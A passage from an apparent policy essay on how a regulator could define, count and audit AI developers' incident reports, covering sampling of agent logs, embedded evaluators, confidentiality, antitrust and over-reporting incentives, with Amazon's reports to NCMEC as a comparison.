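All these methods except the last need common definitions. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernizing its system to allow more detailed reports, but that the result would depend on what companies chose to enter. Amazon had not supplied the files it was reporting. An AI regulator should therefore require developers to report which model was involved, what it had access to, who found the incident and how, and when it happened. Without a fixed counting rule, a developer could also halve its count by bundling incidents together, a practice that helped to lower NCMEC's total in 2024.

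The regulator would also need usage records, as with any incident rate. Amazon's scan shows how an exposure figure helps. If the scan checked at least 2 billion items, its 4,376 confirmed matches come to at most about 2 per million. The regulator would have reason to ask about the method of a company that scanned a similar collection of web data and reported 10 per million, or none.

Auditors can estimate a developer's reporting completeness without comparing it to peers, by checking a random sample of its logs against its reports. But incidents are rare. OpenAI's internal monitoring produced 11 to 50 moderate alerts per million agent runs, and at that rate auditors would have to review between 200,000 and 900,000 runs to find ten. If the developer had reported six of those ten, its true completeness could still be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Auditors would therefore need to screen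 the logs with their own software, then read what it flagged and a smaller random sample of the rest to see what it missed.

The small number of developers helps because a regulator could audit all five on a fixed schedule, as the Federal Railroad Administration does with the largest railroads.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, could check more often than auditors who visit once a year. They might see an incident in the logs before anyone at the company decides whether to report it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company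 could withdraw if an auditor became inconvenient.

An audit law such as Illinois's does not depend on a company's goodwill. But auditors who only check whether a developer followed its own safety plan could approve a company that had left half its incidents out of its reports. For the audits to detect underreporting, the regulator would have to require auditors to compare the developer's logs with its reports, and let auditors and evaluators tell it what they found.

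### Confidentiality, antitrust and defensive reports

Developers can object that agents' logs contain customers' private data and that usage figures are trade secrets. With so few companies, even combined statistics can reveal an individual company's figures. If two developers account for nearly all the incidents in a published total, each can subtract its own count to estimate the other's. Security is also a concern. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning from them, but that sharing information about vulnerabilities carries risks. A regulator could publish the cause of an incident and keep the counts and technical details confidential, but outsiders could not then check its conclusions.

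Antitrust law is one reason for the regulator to collect the figures itself instead of leaving the companies to pool them. Monthly agent-hours show roughly how much a developer sells, and competition authorities are wary of rivals exchanging such figures while they are current, especially in an industry with few companies. One auditor could work for all five developers only if it kept each one's records from the others.

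The most practical objection is that companies will report everything to avoid looking silent. If the regulator questions the developer that files the fewest reports, each developer has a reason to file more than the others, and one will still come last. Amazon faced no such rule, yet it deliberately set what it called an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC learned only in January 2026 that many of the reports were false positives. The Washington Times (2026) notes that such reports overwhelm investigators, who waste time on false leads.

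A regulator can reduce the incentive by counting only incidents confirmed by review, as Amazon's 26,500 were. Review costs money, though, and a developer that must check every report before filing will take longer to file the serious ones. The regulator could let developers file unreviewed reports by the deadline, require them to confirm or withdraw each one within a fixed time, and leave unconfirmed reports out of the rate.
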